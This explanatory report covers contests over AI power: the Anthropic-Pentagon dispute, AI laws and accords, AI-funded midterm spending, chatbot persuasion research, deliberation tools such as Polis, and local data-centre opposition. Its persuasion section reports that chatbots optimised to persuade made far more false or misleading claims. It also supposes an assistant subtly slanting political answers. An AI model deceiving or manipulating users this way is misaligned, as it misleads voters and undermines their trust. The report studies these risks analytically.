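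Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it relies on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. His argument is strongest for software already running in a weapon system, where a supplier's refusal could lead to deaths. It is weaker for a new contract, because the department can read the terms before it signs.

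### Laws and promises

In Europe the contest is more about regulation. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, take a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

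The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet. Its record with the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, suggests that cases take a long time. It opened a case against Musk's social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

Companies also won a delay to some EU rules on AI. In July 2025 dozens of European firms, including ASML and Airbus, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

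In the United States, the states have gone further than Congress, which has passed no comprehensive AI law. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The state then passed a milder law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Texas bans a short list of harmful uses, such as AI designed to encourage suicide.

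The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would cost the same company $600 million. The state laws may still matter, because journalists, investors and courts can hold a company to its published safety plan.

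The federal government has been AI companies' main ally against the states, but it was divided over state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on such laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. AI companies try to influence both federal and state policy, partly by spending on elections.

The White House relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after some of the executives had called for slower development. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026). The accord has no legal force, though NDTV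 Profit's "'Robust Internal Control'" (September 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". He has since put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

A voluntary promise can sometimes be enforced. American regulators can act against a company that deceives its customers, so a firm that advertised its audits and then skipped them could be in trouble. But each company can leave the agreement when it likes. Four days after losing in the Washington court, Anthropic signed next to the president who had ordered every agency to drop it.

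### What does each side control?

| Resource | What companies have | What governments have |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Most AI data centres and the chips in them | Permits for building sites and grid connections |
| Talent | Most leading AI researchers | Visas, security clearances and research grants |
| Revenue | Worldwide sales and investors' money | Taxes, and in large countries much bigger budgets |
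| Contracts | The choice to refuse a customer's terms | The choice to cancel, or to exclude a firm from a supply chain |
| Licences and law | Lawyers, lobbyists and the option of launching elsewhere | Power to write rules, impose fines and ban products |
| Export permits | Products that foreign buyers want | Power to decide which buyers may have them |

Governments' power over AI is mostly the power to block it, while companies control most of what is needed to build it. Beijing can keep Nvidia's chips out of mainland China, even though Nvidia is one of the richest companies in history. Governments also own or regulate most electricity grids, which gives them similar power over data centres. The International Energy Agency, which Singh and Reuel cite, expects data centres' electricity demand to more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year.

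These powers are less useful to a government that wants better AI. Refusing a data centre a grid connection doesn't give the government's own staff a better model. The Defense Production Act might let the US government compel a company to supply an existing model. Nobody has tested in court whether it could make unwilling researchers train a new one without safeguards, and researchers can resign.

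### Does relying on a few suppliers give them leverage?

Hegseth said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and it did replace Claude quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported Michael's estimate that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. He also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, though he had an interest in winning the dispute.

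A supplier has more leverage when it costs more to switch to the next-best option. Suppose one company's AI saves a ministry $500 million a year, the closest rival's would save it $450 million, and moving costs $100 million. Over four years, switching would cost the ministry $300 million in lost savings and moving costs, so that is the most the supplier can extract from it. The limit falls to $200 million if the ministry has already set up both models, and rises to $2 billion if there is no rival.

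The same reasoning applies to the government's hold over Anthropic. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, which the company could afford to lose. The ban on dealing with defence contractors threatened far more, and Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The California court removed the government's strongest means of pressure by blocking that ban, and investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November. The government was therefore limited partly by the courts, which are themselves part of the state.

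The Pentagon didn't get Claude without limits, and Anthropic didn't get a contract that included those limits. But the Pentagon's demand largely prevailed, because other companies supplied AI on its terms. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

Governments can also direct AI companies more easily when there are few of them. Trump could get the heads of six leading AI companies to sign one document, which would be impractical with 600. An official who wants a favour needs to make only a few phone calls, and each executive knows that a rival will take the work if he refuses. China's government has even more control because it can block a product's release.

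That would change if the suppliers refused together. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to force a company to comply. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, but their employers still worked with the Pentagon. Companies that agreed among themselves on what to refuse might also break competition law.

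Most governments are in a weaker position than Washington or Beijing because the companies they rely on are abroad. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, where technology contributed 17.7% of GDP in 2024 and where foreign firms could discourage strict rules by threatening to leave. Such a government can ban a product or fine its maker, but it can't summon the chief executive and set a deadline. The company's home government could also order the company to stop serving that country. For these countries, AI may be moving power towards both foreign companies and foreign governments.

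The American government's position could also weaken if one company's model became much better than its rivals. In April 2026, while agencies were removing Claude, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and fixing security flaws in software. White House officials met Anthropic's chief executive that month to discuss working together on it. The California order cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, although the president had told every agency to stop using the company's technology.

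## Does AI help voters or those who want to sway them?

Companies that want lighter laws can also try to influence who gets elected. Groups funded by AI companies and investors spent heavily on the US midterms of 3 November 2026, the elections for Congress held halfway through a president's term. Campaigns can also use AI chatbots to argue with voters one at a time, and voters can use AI software to find out what they agree on.

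### Who paid?

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, one of the two dominant networks, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Scripps News reports that half of the $80 million raised by its parent organisation, Public First Action, came from Anthropic.

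Each network has one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors (Citation Needed, *Networks*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to the nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may restrict less than it appears to, because a gift for public education lets the group use other donors' money for campaigning.

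The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter rules |
| Main known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
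| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Mancur Olson expected a small group with large stakes to out-organise a large one in contests like this. Here, two small groups with large stakes had opposite aims. They were not the biggest spenders in the election. Elon Musk put in more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million.

### Why do the totals differ?

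Published totals for AI spending on the midterms range from about $50 million to well over $100 million, mainly because they count different things.

The lowest total comes from *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), which counted $29 million from pro-AI groups and $21 million from sceptics shortly before the vote. Rouhandeh included only direct spending on candidates and left out the nonprofits. He also seems to have left out the most expensive race, a New York primary that Alex Bores lost. Bores had far more than $1 million of support from sceptics but is not one of the two candidates listed above that amount. Adding the roughly $23 million that the two networks spent on Bores brings the total to about $73 million, close to the $79 million, across 68 House and Senate seats, in the writer Molly White's tracker.

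The two networks' own totals add up to about $117 million. These can include spending that a tracker of congressional races would miss, such as the over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida and the $3 million that Public First passed to another committee, which backed the Californian state senator Scott Wiener. Adding up every committee's payments would count some dollars twice, because Leading the Future sends money to its two party committees. Leading the Future had also announced commitments of $140 million, but that figure is for money raised, not spent.

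The best figure for what AI super PACs spent on congressional races is $79 million. No published figure covers all the spending, because nonprofits can keep much of what they spend private.

### Did the money change who won?

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time, but this is little evidence that its money affected the results. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 97% chance of winning and eight with an even chance should expect about 43 wins out of 48 even if its money had no effect. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

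Primaries, in which parties choose their candidates, are a better place to look for influence, because voters can't go by party label and in a safe seat the primary effectively picks the member of Congress. In March 2026 the AI group Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republicans in primaries in Texas and North Carolina, and all three won, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). But a group that wants a good record will back candidates who were going to win anyway. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, notes that the AI groups usually supported incumbents, who rarely lose.

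Losses are hard to interpret as well, because groups sometimes send money to a candidate in trouble. In the general election, Leading the Future's allies spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. She might have lost by more without the money, or the money itself might have hurt her. An opposing ad said data centres were "bankrolling her campaign", and her opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

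Bores's race is the closest thing to a direct test. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg puts the total support at $19 million, counting other groups that favour regulation. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had 39% of the vote.

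Bores lost a race in which the two sides spent roughly the same amount. About $18 million went to opposing him or supporting his main rival, Lasher, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Lasher was already the favourite, and nobody can say how many votes Leading the Future's ads moved. Lasher had also campaigned for AI regulation, and he told both companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

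### What else can election money buy?

A donor might be satisfied with frightening other politicians. White, interviewed in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), said one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that a major aim of the spending was to send a message to other candidates thinking of taking a side. A state legislator who saw $8 million of advertising target Bores might decide against writing a bill on AI. This kind of influence is almost impossible to measure because there is no record of a bill that was never written.

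Some people may also have drawn the opposite lesson from this example. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future's super PAC, distanced himself from it in October. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom the super PAC helped in Florida, supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Also in October, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

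Blocking a law is easier than passing one. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and then survive any presidential veto. A few dozen grateful members of Congress can do a lot to stop a bill without ever publicly voting against something popular. But deadlock in Congress only partly suits Leading the Future, because it leaves state laws like New York's in force.

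### What did voters think?

In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. An earlier NBC poll, in March, found that 57% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The two polls used different wording and surveyed different people, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

Many voters connected AI with data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that in the NBC poll 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Three-quarters would oppose one in their own community, and voters in dozens of places contested data centres through local ballot measures.

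These answers don't mean that AI decided the election. A voter can call data centres a major factor when asked about them and say the same about petrol prices, corruption and the war. The economy and living costs ranked higher. Earlier in the year, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people to weigh 39 issues, and AI came 29th. Democrats also did well almost everywhere. In Texas the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, lost despite announcing a halt to new data-centre permits.

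The polls probably matter more for the next Congress than for the last campaign. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members to fear voters on AI more than they fear pro-AI spending. He is an advocate, but the incentive he describes is real, because advertising works best on questions voters have no view about, and by November most had a view about AI.

### Can a chatbot change political opinions?

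Campaigns spend most of their money on advertisements, which carry the same message for everyone. A chatbot can answer each objection a voter raises, as a good canvasser does, but with a million people at once.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and control groups had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

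A conversation with an AI model moved people's views 41% to 52% more than a written message of about 200 words from the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later, which is a lot for a chat of about nine minutes. The version researchers had optimised most for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start.

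In the British study, model size and personal data mattered less than many people had feared. Further training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and the right instructions raised it by up to 27%, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a percentage point. The extra training let even a small open-weight model compete with much larger ones, so a party without a technology company's budget could build a persuasive chatbot. The importance of tailoring is still an open question, because *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that it had a bigger role when 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4 online.

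The instruction that made the models most persuasive was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but it also made them less accurate. About 30% of the checkable claims made by the most persuasive version were false or misleading, roughly twice the usual rate. A plausible explanation is that a model pressed for more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making them up. The false claims may not be what persuades people, but a campaign that trains a chatbot only to persuade will tend to get a less truthful one.

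Attitudes to candidates seem harder to move than attitudes to issues, at least in the United States. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had nearly 6,000 people talk to a chatbot that favoured one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video ads tested in earlier American elections. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. Chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

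Until recently these studies mostly compared AI with a written message, an advertisement or an ordinary member of the public. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues published a preprint, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, that compared it with professionals. AI did better than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more important because giving money away is a sacrifice, unlike moving a slider on a screen.

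### Would it work in a real campaign?

People in experiments agree to take part and are usually paid to finish the conversation. A campaign has to find voters willing to spend nine minutes arguing with its software, and those voters are often already supporters.

Suppose a campaign invites 100,000 opposing voters to chat and 1% accept. If the conversation changes the voting intention of one in ten, as the larger effects above might suggest, the campaign wins over 100 people. If 40% of that effect remains a month later, the campaign has gained 40 votes, or 0.04% of the people it approached.

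Field research on older methods gives similar reasons for caution. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect of ads and canvassing on whom people voted for was zero. Contact long before election day did have effects, but they had usually faded by the time people voted. Most voters in a general election know which party they prefer. Real voters also hear the other side's reply, which experiments usually leave out.

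In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning, once they allowed for the difficulty of getting people to engage. They also thought that ordinary campaigning was far easier to scale up. At those prices AI would be a useful saving, most of all in primaries and local referendums, where voters have weaker opinions and a few hundred votes can settle the result.

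Covert foreign campaigns have mostly struggled to find an audience, but the companies behind popular AI assistants already have hundreds of millions of users who bring up politics of their own accord. A slight political bias in the assistants' answers could reach more voters than any super PAC, and each user would see only their own conversation. There is no good evidence that a company has deliberately done this to swing an election. A company would find it hard to hide this from its staff, and outsiders can test a model by asking it the same questions many times. Still, owning the system matters more here than in any other form of AI persuasion, and a rival campaign can't match that advantage by spending a little more.

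### How does the Habermas Machine write a group's statement?

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind built to find common ground rather than win arguments. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that political decisions are legitimate when they result from free and reasoned discussion.

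Take five residents of the invented town and the question "On what conditions, if any, should the town allow a data centre?"

1. Each resident privately writes a few sentences of opinion.
2. A language model reads all five and drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each resident would rank the drafts, based on what that resident wrote.
4. The system combines the five predicted rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs and looks for the one that beats the others. It shows the group the best few.
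5. The residents rank these drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to them for criticism.
6. The language model writes new drafts that respond to the criticisms, and the group ranks again and makes a final choice.

Counting the rankings separately is a sensible precaution because it gives each resident equal weight. A language model asked only to "summarise the group's view" might give the most space to whoever wrote the most, or to the view most familiar from its training data.

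More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one comparison, a member of each group acted as mediator and wrote a statement from the same opinions the machine had used. Participants preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative. The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result is only weak evidence of how the system would compare with a professional.

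Agreement within groups was about eight percentage points higher after the process. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge in this way. The team got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

Someone who holds a minority view may find that less reassuring. People moved on average towards the majority's position, so the system could be a way of gently persuading the minority to agree. The researchers did find that the revised statements took up the minority's criticisms, which suggests that the minority got something in return. The system also doesn't check facts. If all five residents wrongly believe that the data centre will use no water, it will write a clear and fair statement that repeats the mistake.

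### How does Polis map opinion?

A group statement works for five people but not for 50,000. Polis, an open-source program begun in Seattle in 2012, handles large groups by replacing conversation with voting. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on as many of each other's as they like. Nobody can reply, so participants gain nothing by provoking people.

The votes form a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Polis uses principal component analysis, a method of squeezing many columns into two that keep as much of the variation as possible, to place each person on a flat map. People who voted alike land near each other, and a clustering program divides them into groups. The software then looks for statements that every group supports. For each group it calculates

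(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

and multiplies the results together. The extra 1 and 2 stop a statement with three votes from looking unanimous.

Suppose 80 townspeople are in a group that favours the data centre and 20 are in a group that opposes it, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall agreement | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
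| "Build it as soon as possible" | 80 agree | 0 agree | 80% | 0.04 |
| "Build it only if the company pays for the grid upgrade" | 60 agree | 15 agree | 75% | 0.54 |

An ordinary poll would put the first statement on top. Polis ranks the second far higher because multiplication gives a low score to any statement that one group rejects.

The best-known use is in Taiwan, where volunteer programmers and the government set up a consultation process called vTaiwan after protesters occupied parliament in 2014. In 2015 it took on the ride-hailing company Uber, which was operating without following taxi rules. Participants split into groups for and against Uber. They kept submitting statements in search of wider support and arrived at several that nearly everyone accepted, on subjects such as insurance, licensing and better service from ordinary taxis. The government used these points in new regulations.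 By 2018, vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and its organisers said that more than 80% had led to government action.

vTaiwan helped voters agree on what they wanted but gave them no new way to get it, because ministries had no duty to accept its results. It faded from use in the following years.

American local governments have started to use the same approach. In early 2025 the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted from the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the city's population, cast over a million votes on some 4,000 ideas, and Google's AI tools sorted the results into themes. More than half of the ideas had at least 80% support. Some of that agreement was predictable, since few people oppose ideas such as having more restaurants. The exercise was most useful for identifying things officials could do with little opposition.

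### Can money capture these tools too?

Extra money buys more advertisements and, if AI persuasion depends on recruiting people to talk, more recruits. It doesn't buy extra influence inside a Habermas Machine session, where each participant gets one ranking regardless of wealth. Polis also gives each participant one vote per statement.

A company could also add participants of its own, because Polis usually lets anyone with the link take part. Suppose the data-centre company tells 200 employees to join and vote for "Build it as soon as possible". Polis would place them in the group that already favours the statement. Overall agreement would rise from 80% to 93%, but the Polis score would hardly change, because the opposing group would still disagree. The company could instead create 30 accounts that agree with that statement but vote like its opponents on everything else. If Polis put them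 in the opposing group, 30 of that group's 50 members would now agree, and the score would jump to 0.59.

AI makes such accounts cheap to run, so consultations have to check who takes part. Taiwan did this in 2024 for a consultation on fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. The government sent text messages to 200,000 people chosen at random, and about 450 volunteers, selected to resemble the population, discussed the problem online in small groups moderated by an AI system. Parliament passed a law that year with measures similar to those discussed, including a duty on platforms to verify advertisers. A company can't fill a random sample with its own supporters, although people who accept the invitation may still be unusually interested in politics.

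Whoever commissions the exercise has a subtler form of control because they set the question. The five residents could fully agree on the conditions for a data centre even if most of them, if asked, would have said they didn't want one.

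## What can communities win against companies and governments?

Most of a community's power comes from others depending on it, because it has no army or payroll, usually has no formal vote, and relies on shared norms to get its members to act together. A company may need land near a substation, the unpaid work of volunteer editors, or recordings of a language that few people speak, and the people who can provide these things can refuse. They can also damage the company's reputation, which matters most if the company will need their help again.

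Neighbours rarely make the final decision in disputes over land. They put pressure on councillors, who control the permits and want to be re-elected. When a community wins against a data centre, it is usually because the council decided in its favour under that pressure.

### How many data centres have neighbours stopped?

Between January and March 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data-centre projects worth about $130 billion, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a research group that sells reports on these disputes. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports another 45 projects from April to June. Projects blocked or delayed in all of 2025 were worth $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). The number of active opposition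 groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later (Fortune, 2026), and then barely grew.

These totals overstate the power of local opposition, because most delayed projects can still go ahead. The group's first summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted only $18 billion of that as blocked.

Many local governments have adopted moratoria, which stop new data centre approvals for a fixed time while officials write rules. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counted more than 300 bans and moratoria since 2023, most of them from 2026, though that count can include pauses that have ended. Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble* listed 183 in force in early August, up from 55 in April. New York has a statewide pause on the largest data centres, and Oregon has frozen some state permits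 until July 2027.

Most local pauses on data center building stop very little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells construction forecasts, checked projects one by one and expected only three to be delayed. Those three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with local moratoria. The others already had their approvals, were outside the affected land or would not need a permit until the pause was over. According to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026), Pima County in Arizona exempted the two projects that residents were complaining about, and Guilford County in North Carolina scheduled a hearing on a pause when it had no applications.

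Statewide pauses matter more. Texas stopped issuing some state permits for data centres from September until 17 November, and its governor-elect has promised a new moratorium. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that this would delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity, or more than 10 if it lasted an extra year. The firm expects the United States to add 121 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030, and says slow construction delays far more than the pauses do.

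### What do residents object to?

Opponents of data centres usually mention electricity bills, water, noise, and the loss of farmland or open space. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reports that 54% of American adults thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment in August 2026, up from 39% in January. The share who thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and for the quality of life nearby from 30% to 49%. Opinion was more evenly divided on their effects on local jobs and tax revenue.

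People who lived near a data centre held similar views to people who didn't. So the opposition probably comes more from what people have heard about data centres than from living near one, although many planned sites are larger and more rural than existing ones.

Some evidence supports the worry about bills. A Cornell University study in *Nature Energy* found that rising energy costs associated with AI data centres fell hardest on poorer rural households in 2025, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

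### How did companies and governments respond?

Some developers sued over local moratoriums. In May 2026 Hill County, Texas, voted 3 to 2 for a one-year moratorium. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there argued in federal court that the county had no power to impose it and had made the company's rights worthless. The county repealed the moratorium and adopted an approval process, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). In North Carolina, a state judge rejected Chatham County's one-year moratorium in a case brought by a developer that had already spent $11 million, as Beck (2026) reports in *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*.

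A permanent ban would be even harder to defend in court than a temporary one. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) predicts that courts will strike down almost any total ban on a lawful use of land, which is one reason towns prefer pauses.

Some companies have made concessions. Amazon bought a former university campus in Ashburn, Virginia, for $427 million and filed plans in July 2026 to build four data-centre buildings there. Residents and county officials fought the plan. In October Amazon agreed never to build data centres on the land, to give the county 25 acres and to pay $5 million into its housing fund. The package was worth about $70 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). Amazon and Google have also begun to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept local officials from discussing projects, according to *The Datacenter Backlash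 Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026).

The federal government has mostly sided with developers. President Trump ordered agencies in 2025 to speed up permits, and said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor". But he has urged developers to pay residents a "dividend". *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would make data centres pay the full cost of the transmission upgrades they need.

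State governments could override local bans, as some have done with local limits on housing, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that data centres are too unpopular for that. Many states are instead making developers bear more of the cost. From January, Virginia will require those reserving grid capacity to commit for 14 years and put up collateral of as much as $1.5 million per megawatt, so a 500-megawatt project could need $750 million. Similar rules already cover more than half of planned American data-centre capacity, and Rystad Energy expects them to outlast the moratoria.

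### The Trident data centre in Aurora, Colorado

Vantage Data Centers proposed a 500-megawatt data centre called Trident on 108 acres at the edge of Aurora, a city next to Denver. It would have been the largest announced in Colorado and could have received up to $39 million in city tax rebates. Residents objected to the water and power it would use and to an industrial site so close to their homes.

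Opponents of new data centers in Aurora lost for months. The city council rejected a six-month moratorium in August 2026 and an indefinite one in October, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026). Meanwhile, Mayor Mike Coffman visited the site, changed his mind, and told colleagues that the city's rules were "really ill-equipped" for such projects.

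On 23 November, before a packed chamber, the council voted unanimously to stop reviewing new applications across much of the city until the end of September 2027 or until it adopts new rules. It left undeveloped land to the east open to data centres. That evening Coffman announced that Vantage had abandoned Trident. The timing suggests opposition drove the company away, but Vantage may have had other reasons too.

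Days later, residents learned that Microsoft had applied, hours before the pause took effect, to build a data centre in the same area. Its building would be about a quarter of Trident's size. Tara Miller, a resident, complained that fighting "city by city, plot of land by plot of land" was not working. Ten other Colorado cities and counties had adopted pauses in 2026.

### What has AI done to volunteers' websites?

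AI assistants got much of their information from training on text and code that volunteers published for free. They now answer many of the questions that used to bring people to the volunteers' sites.

Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025) that page views by people had fallen by about 8% in a year. He blamed generative AI, search engines that answer questions directly, and social media. Fewer visitors could mean fewer new editors and donors. But the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, so researchers have looked for comparisons.

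*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared articles by how much they overlapped with what ChatGPT could write. Among newly created, popular articles, views and edits fell more where the overlap was large. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl) covered 12 language editions and found that traffic generally rose, but by less in languages from countries where ChatGPT was available. Both results suggest that ChatGPT had a modest negative effect on engagement with Wikipedia in ChatGPT's first year or so.

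The evidence is stronger for Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

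AI only partly explains the decline in questions on Stack Overflow. The decline began around 2014, and many users blamed unfriendly moderation. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that activity fell on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT arrived, but not in Reddit's programming communities. They think Reddit's stronger social ties protected it. People who visit for company have less reason to switch to a chatbot than people who only want an answer.

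Activity is rising in open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and improve, but some maintainers have lost income or time. GitHub, the main site for hosting code, reported that developers made nearly a billion code changes there in 2025, about 25% more than a year before. The company behind Tailwind CSS, a free tool for designing web pages, sold extra products to people who came to read its instructions. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, said that visits to the instructions were down by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever used the tool. AI assistants could use the tool for people, who no longer needed to visit, and Wathan laid off three of his four engineers.

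The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data for billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In 2025 fewer than 5% of reports described real flaws, down from more than 15% in earlier years. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed AI-written reports for much of the wasted effort, and the project stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

### What can volunteers refuse?

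Volunteers can't withdraw work they have already contributed. When Stack Overflow's owner agreed in 2024 to supply the site's content to OpenAI, some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The company restored the answers and suspended some of the users. Its terms and the site's open licence allowed the company to keep the text, and the programmers who wrote it received none of the payment.

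Volunteers have more bargaining power when they can withhold future work. In 2023 Stack Overflow told its volunteer moderators to stop removing most posts they suspected were written by AI. Moderators went on strike in June, spam and bad answers piled up, and in August the company agreed to rules that let them remove such posts again. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began testing AI-written summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles. Editors objected, and the foundation paused the test within days.

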